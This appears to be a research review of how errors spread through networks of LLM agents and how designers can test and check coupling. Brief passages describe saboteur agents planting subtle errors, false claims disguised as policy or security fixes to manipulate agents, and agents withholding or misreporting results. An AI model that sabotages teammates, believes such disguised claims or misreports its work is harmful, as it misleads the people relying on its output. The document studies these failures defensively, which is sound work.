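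Niu and colleagues prove that the branching number is as low as possible when every agent has exactly the minimum number of links, if such a network exists. In an uneven network, the branching number depends on the spectral radius, which is never smaller than the average number of links. Giving a hub extra links can therefore raise the branching number without helping the least connected agent reach 16 links.

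Within the middle range, fewer links always mean less contagion, so risk rises across the range rather than dipping. The range's limits depend on the target the designer chooses. Lowering the target to 85% would reduce the minimum to 10 links, so 10 to 12 links would work even at a susceptibility of 2/3.

The minimum also depends on the agents' answers being independent. Agents that run on the same model share most of their mistakes, so sixteen other agents on that model would hardly improve the vote.

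The two requirements also rest on inconsistent assumptions about how agents behave. Niu and colleagues calculate accuracy by assuming that agents follow the majority of what they read, but they calculate contagion by assuming that each false message has the same chance of convincing an agent, however many correct messages arrive with it. An agent that followed the majority of 17 views would usually ignore a single false one, so contagion would be a much smaller problem as long as errors were rare.

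The researchers also simulated the contagion half of the model, without the vote. They counted it as an outbreak when at least seven of the 32 agents adopted the claim.

| Susceptibility | Outbreaks with 16 links per agent | Outbreaks with 30 links per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4.6% | 19.6% |
| 2/3 | 26.6% | 58.4% |

Outbreaks, which resemble large cascades more closely than wrong exam answers do, generally became more common as the number of links rose. Keeping the branching number below one made outbreaks rarer but didn't eliminate them. At a susceptibility of 1/3 and 16 links, the branching number was 0.64 and nearly one run in 20 had an outbreak.

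### When each sender has a fixed budget

The upper limit depends on the assumption that an agent with more links sends more in total. Suppose instead that a mistaken agent causes 1.8 exposures altogether and divides them equally among its k neighbours. Each neighbour then receives 1.8/k exposures on average, and the branching number is

k × (1.8/k) × q = 1.8q.

The number of links cancels out, much as it does in a sandpile, so the branching numbers for the three susceptibilities in the example are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 at any density. The same holds for uneven networks, because each sender's shares add up to one, which gives the matrix of shares a spectral radius of one whatever the pattern of links.

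If 1.8q is below one, there is no upper limit on the number of links, and if it is above one, removing links doesn't help. This applies only to the early growth of an error. In simulations with a susceptibility of 2/3, the share of runs with an outbreak still varied between 15.8% and 28.2% as the number of links changed.

Whether a real team has such a budget depends on how its agents communicate. A heat-pump researcher has one if it can consult only one colleague per round, because with more possible partners it talks to each less often, but not if its notes go automatically to every linked agent. Software can copy text easily, so most pipelines probably work more like the automatic arrangement. A fixed budget would also make correct messages less frequent, so the accuracy table above would need changes.

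A receiving agent's limited attention could have a similar effect. In the codeword experiment by Xie and colleagues, each link had less influence in the mesh than in the chain.

### A test in which agents compared two numbers

Niu and colleagues tested their prediction on teams of six grok-4.3 agents. They first linked each agent to two others in a ring, then added links until each agent had four and finally five. In each of 36 fictional two-choice tasks, they planted a false answer in one agent and passed it to that agent's neighbours. In 12 of the tasks, they let the false answer keep spreading.

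| Links per agent | Average number of neighbours that adopted the false answer | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it | Share of the other five agents that eventually adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33% | 33% |

The number of first adopters rose in proportion to the number of links, as the fixed-exposure version of the model predicts. But the set-up made this result almost inevitable. Each agent had a private source that pointed to the right answer, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. The false message had a stated reliability of 80%. In all 420 decisions, the agent chose the source with the higher stated reliability, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources were below 80%, so one in three exposed neighbours adopted the false answer.

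The experiment therefore tests whether the model follows a rule about stated reliability. It reveals little about natural errors, where an agent such as the heat-pump writer has to judge whether another agent's sales figure is plausible without being told how reliable it is.

Niu and colleagues report no evidence that an intermediate density of links works best. Their set-up couldn't have produced such a result, because only agents with the false answer sent messages. Links could therefore spread the error but not correct it. The final share of agents with the false answer levelled off at 33% because, at four links per agent, that answer had already reached every agent that would accept it.

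### Nearly flat scores at different densities

Recent experiments that measure accuracy at several densities find small differences. In *MOC*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built random networks of seven agents and varied the share of possible links that were present. They ran Gemma 2 on six tests, and Qwen 2.5 on a coding test (HumanEval) and a general exam (MMLU).

| Density | Gemma, average of six tests | Qwen, coding | Qwen, general exam |
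|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| 0.5 | 77.9% | 84.8% | 82.8% |
| 0.7 | 77.3% | 84.2% | 82.1% |
| 1.0 | 77.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

A density of 0.5 scores best in every column, which fits Shen and colleagues' claim, but the margins are too small to mean much. The coding test has 164 problems, so the gap between 82.9% and 84.8% is three problems. Gemma's coding scores ranged only from 76.2% to 77.4% across the four densities. A single Gemma agent averaged 72.3% on the six tests, so working in a team made far more difference than the team's density.

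Guan and colleagues mainly studied what each agent reads. In their method, an agent sees the original messages from two steps back as well as those from its direct neighbours, and a smaller model merges messages that repeat each other. This raised Gemma's average at every density, with the largest gain at 0.3, from 77.3% to 79.1%. The sparsest network then scored best, but by only about 0.1 points over the network with a density of 0.5. If the peak moves this easily, a designer can't assume that the best density for one system will be best for another.

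Accuracy fell more clearly at high density in an experiment with hostile agents. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested teams of five agents running on small models. Three agents in each team had instructions to slip subtle errors into the discussion. On mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy levelled off at six of the ten possible links and fell noticeably beyond seven.

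Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that the agents had too much to read. Another likely reason is that extra links let the three saboteurs reach more agents. The fall was sharp under standard ways of combining the agents' answers and much milder when the system gave less weight to agents with a poor record.

When most agents in a team are trying to mislead the others, the best number of links may be zero. On 50 coding problems, an honest agent's accuracy fell from 32% before the team communicated to 16% afterwards, in both a chain and a random network. The exact figures are doubtful because the model that graded the code was unreliable. Such a team also isn't a good guide to teams whose agents make ordinary mistakes.

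### Links multiplied by rounds

There may be no best density unless the number of rounds is fixed. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) argue that the number of colleagues an agent reads and the number of rounds matter only through their product.

Their argument concerns agents that disagree with the team's most common answer. Suppose such an agent reads k colleagues' answers in each round, and each colleague with the common answer has a 10% chance of persuading it. If nearly everyone else already agrees, the chance that the agent still disagrees is 0.9ᵏ after one round and 0.9ᵏʳ after r rounds. Four colleagues over three rounds and two colleagues over six rounds both give 0.9¹², or about 28%.

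Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this on teams of 10 and 30 agents running a small Qwen model. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means all agents give the same answer. On mathematics problems, with 10 agents and a product of 12, agreement was between 0.66 and 0.69 however they divided the product.

The rule worked less well with a single round. One comparison used multiple-choice questions and 10 agents, and kept the number of colleagues each agent read per round times the number of rounds at four. Agreement was about 0.97 when each agent read four colleagues in one round, but between 0.86 and 0.89 with fewer colleagues and more rounds. So the product isn't a reliable guide to agreement in a pipeline with only one round.

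If the rule holds, changing the number of rounds could change which density works best. Shen and colleagues ran their GPT-4o teams for three rounds. A team with half as many links and six rounds would reach about the same level of agreement, so it might also be about as accurate.

However, greater agreement does not always bring greater accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared fully connected teams with teams whose agents had no links and only reread their own answers. Team accuracy differed by less than five percentage points on all three tests. On hard mathematics problems, it rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28% in both groups. Most of the benefit in these teams came from a second attempt, so accuracy hardly depended on density.

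### Shorter paths with the same number of links

Adding links also shortens the paths between agents, and density tests usually can't separate these two changes. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) isolated path length by comparing eight networks that each had 16 agents and 24 links. Every agent had three neighbours, but the average distance between two agents ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 steps across the networks.

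The agents searched for the highest point on a hidden landscape. In each of 15 rounds, an agent picked a square on a grid, saw its score and read everything its neighbours had tried. On rugged landscapes, He and colleagues found no sign that longer paths between agents helped. Some researchers had expected them to, because slow communication leaves time to explore different places. Longer paths lowered the score slightly when agents began at random squares, and had no clear effect when agents received no advice on where to begin.

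Path length changed the average score by less than 3 points out of 100 across all the networks. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told agents to choose their first square at random raised the average score by 9.4 points. Without that sentence, nearly every agent started in the centre of the grid, so the team wasted its first round on one square.

The agents also imitated one another heavily. With the extra sentence, 86% of their later moves landed within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% for people who had played a similar game. Within a few rounds most of the team was searching the same area, so it hardly mattered who was linked to whom. A search game has no false claims to pass on, but a research team whose agents all start from the same web page could narrow its search in the same way.

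### More agents or more links

Studies of team size are easy to mistake for studies of density. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents from one to eight and found that accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as the team grew. This pattern appeared only with their larger models, of about 70 billion parameters. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters didn't benefit from working in a team.

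In their design, agents speak in turn and read the whole conversation so far. Density therefore stays at its maximum as the team grows, while each agent reads more colleagues. Extra agents also add text, so the researchers ran a version that used meaningless filler to keep the total length the same for every team size. In that version, one model scored 61% on abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Too much text therefore doesn't fully explain the drop from four agents to eight.

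These scores come from 17 questions that the researchers repeated three times, so the difference between four agents and eight is about four answers out of 51. Even a more reliable result wouldn't establish the best density, because a team of eight could do worse than a team of four by having too many links per agent or too many agents for the task. An experiment would have to vary the number of links in a team of fixed size to distinguish these explanations, as Shen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues did.

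Density experiments have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Niu and colleagues note that each step from the ring to the mesh adds links but also changes path lengths and the numbers of closed triangles and repeated exposures. Yu and colleagues show that the effect of an error also depends on which agent's output counts as the team's answer. Adding a link to an agent whose work never reaches the final answer raises density without changing the answer.

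### Links between modules and rare failures

All these experiments vary links within a single group, but the sandpile optimum concerns links between groups. The experiments therefore provide no evidence for or against the sandpile result, whether the curve peaks at medium density or stays flat.

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of links between modules of agents while keeping the links within each module fixed. Such a test could be small, since two modules of three agents each would allow anything from zero to nine links between them.

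In the most closely related work, an experiment by Huang and colleagues described in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, agents chose their own links. Agents with diverse values built links between clusters and did better on complex problems than agents with similar values, which formed dense, closed clusters. This supports having some links between groups, but the diversity itself may have helped. The experiment measured performance, so it doesn't show whether those links made large failures rarer.

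Most of the density tests also measure averages, which can hide a change in rare failures. Suppose a better design cuts the share of runs in which the whole team goes wrong from 1% to 0.3%, the same 70% reduction as in the sandpile simulations. Average accuracy would rise by at most 0.7 percentage points. In a test with 1,000 questions and accuracy of around 80%, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about 1.3 points, so the test would probably miss the improvement.

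Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. They called a cascade global if it reached at least half of the agents, and measured how many agents had to share the post at the start to set one off. For three of the four posts, global cascades started more easily in random networks with an average of five contacts per agent than in those with two. For the post about gun rights, they started more easily in the sparser network, where a starting group of about 3% of agents was enough, compared with 6% in the denser one.

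The exception makes sense because agents with few contacts often shared that post after seeing a single contact share it. More links can therefore make large cascades easier or harder to start, even among agents that run on the same model. But Baumann and Starnini tested only two densities of this kind of network, and finding a best or worst density in the middle requires at least three.

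## When does more communication reduce errors?

Although planted errors usually spread further in teams with more links, communication also gives agents a chance to catch each other's mistakes. Experiments with different team designs show some of the harm from isolating agents, and a model of shared search shows why a team may need a minimum number of links.

### One agent and four kinds of team

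Kim and colleagues published their comparison of team designs in December 2025. The April 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task and design. Every design had the same average budget of 4,800 tokens per task, so the agents in a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

In the design without communication, three agents work separately and a final step merges their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the peer-to-peer design, three agents debate for three rounds. In the centralized design, a coordinator assigns work to three agents and checks what they send back. The hybrid design adds some direct messages between those agents.

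| Design | Links between agents | Reported error amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| No communication | 0 | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Peer to peer | 3 | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Central coordinator | 3 | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | More than 3 | 5.1 | 45.2% |

### What "error amplification" measures

The factor of 17.2 for a team without communication can't be the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, although the name suggests this and the first version of the paper defined it that way. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.87. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives another limit. If agents work on separate subtasks and one mistake spoils the result, the ratio can't exceed the number of agents, which is three here.

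The revised version separates two measures, one of which is the task-level factor, the ratio of error rates. Calculated from the average success rates in the table, this ratio is 1.18 for the team without communication and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three.

The values from 4.4 to 17.2 belong to the trace-level factor, which Kim and colleagues estimate from "execution-trace token analysis", an analysis of the text that agents produce as they work. They give no formula, so a reader can't recompute it. In a summary for Google's research blog, they describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but such a rate couldn't exceed 100%.

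The trace-level factor is also a weak predictor of success. Kim and colleagues use one value per design for all tasks, and in their statistical model the factor has no significant effect by itself. A higher value was associated with lower success mainly on tasks where a single agent already did well. The first version of their paper also reported that errors did more damage when agents had many tools, but that effect was no longer significant in the revision, which added two sets of tasks.

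The rate of factual errors is easier to interpret. Designs with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, while the team without communication made 4.6% more. This is decent evidence that communication reduces errors, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from the figures of 17.2 and 4.4.

### Why these factors do not show a best number of links

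The factor falls as links are added, from 17.2 with no links to an average of 6.1 with three links and 5.1 for the hybrid. The three-link average covers the star, at 4.4, and the peer-to-peer team, at 7.8. Without the peer-to-peer team, the factor would have a minimum in the middle, like the sandpile curve.

Even the count of zero links is debatable. If connections to the merging step are included, three designs have three links each, and their factors are 17.2, 7.8 and 4.4.

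A better explanation is that the coordinator checks the work by comparing the workers' reasoning before combining their answers. The two designs with a coordinator also have the two lowest factors. If the factor counts only errors that survive, a coordinator that caught 74% of errors would explain the whole drop from 17.2 to 4.4. To separate the effect of checking from the effect of linking agents, an experiment would need a coordinator that only forwards messages, and a group of isolated agents whose answers all go through a checker.

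The hybrid, with its extra links, did have more coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what (12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the coordinator alone). It also had more accumulated rounding and conversion errors (26.4%, compared with 18.3%). The extra links may not be the cause, however, because the hybrid also had the most complicated procedure and spread the same budget over an average of 44 turns, compared with the coordinator's 28.

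### Gains and losses by type of task

The value of a team depended mostly on whether the agents could divide the task. The table shows success rates for the single agent and three of the team designs. The last two rows are averages of the published results for nine models, with only 20 tasks each.

| Task | Single agent | No communication | Central coordinator | Peer to peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
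| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% |

In financial analysis, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. A team with a coordinator raised success by 81% relative to a single agent, and a team without communication raised it by 57%.

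Crafting is different because every action changes the materials available for the next one. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs didn't need separate agents. All four team designs did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Communication reduced these losses, but the agents needed to communicate only because the task had been divided among them.

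The two communicating designs in the table beat the team without communication on every kind of task except the command-line ones. Kim and colleagues also ran the web research tasks on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and every communicating design again beat the isolated agents. This supports communication within a team, though the comparison is a little unfair to the isolated agents, because agents can vote without exchanging messages.

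The case for having a team at all is weaker. The study's most robust result is that the gains from using a team shrink once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the software tasks, adding a coordinator raised GPT-5 nano's success rate from 5% to 35%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70% to 50%. With only 20 tasks, either figure could easily be off by 20 points.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) also objects that the statistical model doesn't separate the size of a task from the design of the team. A large task gives agents more to divide and more chances to go wrong. A designer therefore can't assume a design will keep its advantage on a much longer task of the same kind.

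### A search in which links remove wrong ideas

*Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which agents look for one hidden answer. The answer consists of several literals, or single assertions, such as "the fault occurs only when setting 3 is on". Agents build candidate answers by adding one literal per round, test some of these candidates, and tell their neighbours the results.

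Suppose the heat-pump team wants to explain a sudden fall in sales, and everyone assumes that a subsidy ended in March. If one researcher finds that it didn't and can tell the others, they can drop every explanation that depends on that assumption instead of building on it.

The condition for wrong ideas to die out comes from a balance between branching and pruning:

1. Each wrong candidate that survives a round branches into b longer candidates, which are all wrong too.
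2. An agent receives results from d neighbours, each of which runs m tests per round.
3. Each result has a chance q of ruling out a given wrong candidate. The candidate therefore survives one neighbour's results with chance 1 − mq, and those of all d neighbours with chance (1 − mq)ᵈ.

In each round, the number of wrong candidates is multiplied by

b(1 − mq)ᵈ.

This is a branching number for wrong ideas. Each added link lowers it here, which never happens in the adoption model that Xie and colleagues use.

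The chance q changes as candidates get longer. Over a search of depth T, wrong candidates become fewer if the product of the T − 1 multipliers is below one. Taking logarithms gives the critical communication degree, which is the number of links each agent needs:

d = (T − 1) ln b / [−Σ ln(1 − mqₜ)],

where qₜ is the value of q in round t and the sum runs over the rounds. The formula leaves out the agent's own tests, which matter little when there are many more wrong candidates than tests.

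### Six links or seven

In the simplest case that Zheng and colleagues test, the answer contains four of 16 possible literals, each candidate branches into two, and each agent runs one test per round. A candidate in round t contains t literals, so the result for a random literal rules it out with chance t/16. For tasks like this, the researchers simplify the condition to

d ≈ 2 × 16 × ln 2 / 4 ≈ 5.5.

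But the prediction they compare with their experiments is 6.10. An appendix contains the likely reason, which is that messages arrive one round late. Agents have nothing to read in the first round, so wrong candidates double without any pruning from neighbours. Only the second and third rounds then count in the sum:

3 ln 2 / [−ln(14/16) − ln(13/16)] ≈ 6.10.

The same correction reproduces their prediction of 10.90 for a larger task with 46 literals and a depth of six.

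| Links per agent | Multiplier in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.34 | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.03 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With six links, the number of wrong candidates stays almost level, and with seven it falls. Success changes gradually between the two because the search is so short. In simulations with rule-based agents, the change became sharper as the search got deeper.

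### Four types of search

The number of links an agent needs depends on how much one test result reveals about other agents' candidates. Zheng and colleagues distinguish four types of task.

| Type | Example | What a failed test rules out | Links needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | Guessing a password | Only that guess | None |
| Chain | Following pointers, each of which reveals the next | Nothing that other agents could skip | None if there is time for every step, otherwise no number is enough |
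| Hierarchical | Narrowing a fault down to one component | Everything on that branch | More as the search gets deeper |
| Factorizable | Finding a combination of settings | Every candidate that contains the refuted literal | Fewer as the search gets deeper |

Links between agents can still save a little work in a needle search, such as guessing a password, by preventing two agents from trying the same guess. Adding agents also helps in a needle search, but not in a chain, where no agent can start a step before the previous one ends.

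The last two types differ in how widely a result applies. In a hierarchical search, the agents spread over more and more branches, so one agent's findings become less relevant to the others. With two branches at each step, one test per agent and no delay, the formula requires about five links at depth 10 and about 11 at depth 20. In a factorizable search, longer candidates contain more literals that a test could refute, so doubling the depth roughly halves the number of links needed.

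Unlike the minimum in the voting model, these don't depend on forming a majority. A single colleague who has tested a wrong idea can be enough to rule it out.

### Tests with 40 agents

Zheng and colleagues tested the prediction on three factorizable tasks: the simple case above, a search for a faulty configuration in aircraft collision-avoidance software (TCAS), and a search for the terms in a physical equation. Each team had 40 agents, and each agent had 0, 8, 16, 24 or 39 links. The researchers estimated the critical number by interpolation, so a value between 6 and 7 comes from results at 0 and 8 links.

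Agents that followed fixed rules matched the theory closely. The largest difference was in the physics task, where they needed on average 17% more links than predicted.

Language models came close to the theory on some tasks when software sent every result to the neighbours automatically. When the agents decided for themselves what to report, they usually needed more links. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for automatic reporting and the second is for agents that chose what to report. Both are for teams instructed to work for the group.

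| Model | Negative results reported | Simple case (theory: 6.1) | TCAS (theory: 10.9) | Physics (theory: 6.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52% | 6.6, 12.8 | 12.8, 17.7 | 8.8, 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 6.6, 16.0 | 12.9, 29.2 | 8.3, 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 73% | 6.4, 7.9 | 10.5, 12.9 | 11.0, 13.0 |
| GPT-6 luna | 84% | 6.9, 7.1 | 10.1, 13.7 | 8.2, 8.5 |

The main problem was that agents didn't report their results. The prompt allowed them to lie, but they misreported fewer than 1.3% of results. The larger Qwen model sent nothing 27% of the time, and it left out negative results, which eliminate wrong candidates, more often than positive ones. The less a model reported, the more the number of links needed rose under free reporting, with a correlation of −0.91 between the reporting rate and the relative increase. Telling agents to pursue their own success instead of the team's made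 no consistent difference.

Automatic reporting didn't stop agents from working on the same ideas, which was the second problem. They often built on already confirmed literals and left the doubtful ones untested, or repeated a neighbour's tests. In the extreme case where all agents start each round from the same candidate, the simple task in theory needs about 16 ln 2 ≈ 11 links, twice the 5.5 from the simple formula.

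More reasoning made the crowding worse. As GPT-6 luna's reasoning effort increased, the average number of different literals the agents tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in the TCAS task and from 14.2 to 8.8 in the physics task. The number of links needed rose in almost every setting. Individual agents were still at least as likely to finish the search, and often more likely, so higher effort made the team less able to benefit from its links without making it worse at the task.

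### When the messages can be wrong

All these searches rely on tests that give the right result. A true negative result can only remove wrong candidates, so extra links carry little risk as long as agents report honestly. However, an agent may lose all its candidates at once and have nothing left to test, which would leave its neighbours with less evidence. Zheng and colleagues suggest this as one reason a team might need more links than predicted, but they don't show that it caused the differences they measured.

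False results would be a more serious problem. Suppose each message has an independent 2% chance of wrongly ruling out the right answer, and agents believe everything they receive. The chance that an agent has discarded the right answer is 33% after 20 messages and 87% after 100. An intermediate number of links could then be best, because too few would let wrong ideas multiply and too many would eliminate the right one.

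The upper limit would move if the receiving agent could repeat a test before acting on the result. A link between agents therefore helps most when it carries a specific result that rules something out and the evidence needed to check it. For example, "The subsidy ran until June, according to this government notice" meets both conditions, but "Sales grew by 40%" sent without the table rules nothing out and can't be checked.

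## How can a designer choose and test the level of coupling?

The safest number of links depends on what the agents send, how readily they accept it and how much harm a large failure would do, so a designer can't copy it from another team. A practical approach is to plant errors in a few candidate designs and count how often a single error spreads to most of the agents.

### A test in six steps

1. Decide which loss to avoid before running anything. For the heat-pump team, it might be a wrong figure in the published report. For a larger team, it might be half of the agents relying on the same false claim.
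2. Map the links from logs of what each agent's model read, not from the design diagram. Shared files count as links.
3. Plant one known error per run, starting with a different agent each time, and run the same task without the error for comparison.
4. For each link, count how often the receiving agent adopts an error, and how often a correct message makes a mistaken agent change its answer.
5. Vary the links inside modules while keeping the links between modules fixed, then do the reverse.
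6. Compare how often each design suffers the loss from step 1, with the same budget of messages or tokens for every design.

A planted error should resemble the mistakes the agents already make. Yu and colleagues had a model change one name, relation, date or quantity and leave the rest of the text alone. In some runs, the designer should plant the error in the brief that all the agents share, because cutting links between agents doesn't protect against an error there. A few runs with no links will show how often the agents make the same mistake independently.

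Yu and colleagues settled on 100 measurements per agent, because the spread between repeated samples was then about a fifth of what it was with five. That may be enough to find the weakest agent, but it's too few to tell whether errors will grow. If 12 of 100 exposed agents adopt an error, the true adoption rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 20%. In a mesh of 12 agents, where each agent has 11 links, the branching number could then be anywhere from 0.8, where errors die out, to 2.2, where they grow. With 1,000 exposures and the same adoption rate, the range narrows to between 1.1 and 1.6. A designer can reach 1,000 exposures by pooling results from similar links, but shouldn't pool messages from a coordinator with messages to one.

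Equal budgets are necessary because a denser team usually sends more messages, and the extra computation alone may improve its answers. A designer can keep the budget fixed by capping what each agent reads. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits how many other agents' messages reach each agent and replaces the full history with a shared summary. The system helped mainly on hard reasoning tasks. On simpler tasks, such as following instructions, the coordination overhead outweighed the benefit, so the comparison should also include a single agent.

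### An example with 12 agents

Suppose the designer measures 0.12 adoptions per link, so each agent that receives an error has a 12% chance of adopting it. In a full mesh of 12 agents, the branching number is 11 × 0.12 = 1.32. If the designer splits the agents into three separate modules of four, each agent has three links and the branching number falls to 3 × 0.12 = 0.36.

Separate modules can't share anything, so the designer considers two intermediate designs. One links the three module leaders to each other. The other links every agent to one agent in each of the other modules. The table gives the average number of new errors that one error directly causes, and the share of errors that eventually reach at least six of the 12 agents. In the calculation, an error has one chance to pass along each link, independently of the other links.

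| Design | Links | New errors per error | Errors that reach six or more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate modules | 18 | 0.36 | None |
| Leaders linked | 21 | 0.42 | 0.7% |
| Every agent linked to both other modules | 30 | 0.60 | 4.3% |
| Full mesh | 66 | 1.32 | 47% |

The third design has a branching number well below one, but about one error in 23 still reaches half of the agents.

Now add a check that stops 80% of errors on every link, which lowers the adoptions per link from 0.12 to 0.024.

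| Design | New errors per error with the check | Errors that reach six or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate modules | 0.07 | None |
| Leaders linked | 0.08 | Under 0.01% |
| Every agent linked to both other modules | 0.12 | Under 0.01% |
| Full mesh | 0.26 | 0.2% |

With the check, even the full mesh is safer than the design with linked leaders was without it.

Checking every link may be impractical. If the designer links the leaders and checks only the three links between them, the average number of new errors falls only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.37. But the share of errors that reach six or more agents falls from 0.7% to 0.09%, because a large cascade has to cross at least one of those three links. A designer who looked only at the average would probably decide the checks weren't worthwhile.

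The example ignores corrections, so the design with the fewest links always looks safest. To decide whether to link the leaders, the designer also needs the other half of step 4. Most designers would accept a 0.09% chance that an error spreads to half the team if linking the leaders raises ordinary accuracy from 80% to 84%, but many wouldn't if it raises accuracy by only half a percentage point. The example also doesn't cover an error in the common brief.

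### What it costs to test for rare cascades

If large cascades happen in one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in n runs is 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs, so a designer who sees no large cascade in that many runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one large cascade occurs, the designer needs about 4,700 runs in total for the same confidence.

A good design can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the target, there is still a 78% chance of at least one large cascade in 3,000 runs.

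Comparing two designs can take even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.3%, the designer needs about 2,100 runs of each design. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.03%, the designer needs about 21,000 of each.

The cost of this test depends on the task. Xie and colleagues' small teams used about 31,000 tokens per successful run with moderate checking, so 3,000 runs would take about 93 million tokens. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists Composer 2.5, an inexpensive coding model, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the whole test would cost about $50 to $230. But the cheapest run of a large coding team in the same article cost $1,339, and 3,000 of those would cost about $4 million.

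Planting errors greatly reduces the number of runs the test needs, because the designer doesn't have to wait for mistakes to happen. Suppose earlier runs show that 5% of ordinary runs contain a first error. To keep large cascades below 1 in 1,000 runs, no more than 2% of those errors may grow into large cascades. If the designer plants about 150 errors and none leads to a large cascade, that is enough to show this with 95% confidence. This conclusion depends on the 5% being accurate and on planted errors spreading like natural ones.

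Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't give the same assurance. If one task in 50 reliably causes a large cascade, a test that repeats ten tasks 300 times each has an 82% chance of including no such task. The designer should also repeat at least the cheaper tests after changing the model.

### Checking messages before others rely on them

The best-tested check in this setting is the software layer that Xie and colleagues placed between agents. It works on single claims:

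1. It intercepts each message and splits it into separate factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed.
3. It passes claims that follow from the record and blocks those that contradict it.
4. It handles new claims according to a policy. The light policy passes them on with a warning, the balanced policy verifies those from influential agents such as coordinators and summarisers, and the strict policy verifies all of them.
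5. If it blocks a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.

The researchers planted false claims in teams built with three frameworks. The table shows averages over those teams and three ways of presenting the false claims. An output counts as usable only if the team also finished its task.

| Defence | Final output free of the planted error | Usable and free of it | Tokens per such output | Seconds per such output |
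|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Light policy | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced policy | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict policy | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Verifying every new claim used nearly twice as many tokens as verifying only those from influential agents, but protected just one more run in 100. This is good evidence for concentrating checks on hubs, which the 12-agent example also suggests.

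Some results were weaker than the averages suggest. In the star-shaped LangGraph team, the light policy protected only 58% of runs when the false claim looked like company policy. When the false claim looked like an urgent security fix, each of the three policies protected 77%. Most of the tests used disguises like these, so they measure resistance to manipulation more than resistance to honest mistakes. The layer could also check claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, and a team working on an open question may have nothing comparable.

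Finding errors was almost useless without the power to block them. When the researchers removed blocking from the strict version, 3% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2% with no defence, even though the agents used nearly five times as many tokens. An agent provides similarly little protection if it writes "this figure looks doubtful" in a log but the writer keeps using the figure.

Early checks also leave less to undo. In one software team, agents had done one round of work based on an error when it was corrected at the second message, and about four rounds when it was corrected at the sixth. A later correction follows more work almost by definition, but agents must also accept it when their plans and code already depend on the mistake.

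### Repairing one agent

REPA, the method Yu and colleagues use to predict how errors spread, can also help a designer who can't check every agent find the faulty one. It measures how much worse each agent's work is than in a healthy run, then subtracts the part explained by worse input. The agent with the largest remainder is the likely source of the fault.

In a test where the researchers disabled one agent, this method found the source 77% of the time and wrongly flagged a healthy agent 5% of the time. Picking agents whose work had changed a lot found the source 43% of the time and wrongly flagged a healthy agent 23% of the time.

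They then gave documents from a search to a single agent chosen by REPA. Compared with no search, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. It used only 55% to 60% as many tokens as giving the same documents to every agent. Compared with that broader approach, it was two points less accurate with one model, four points more accurate with another, and less accurate by a wider margin with the third.

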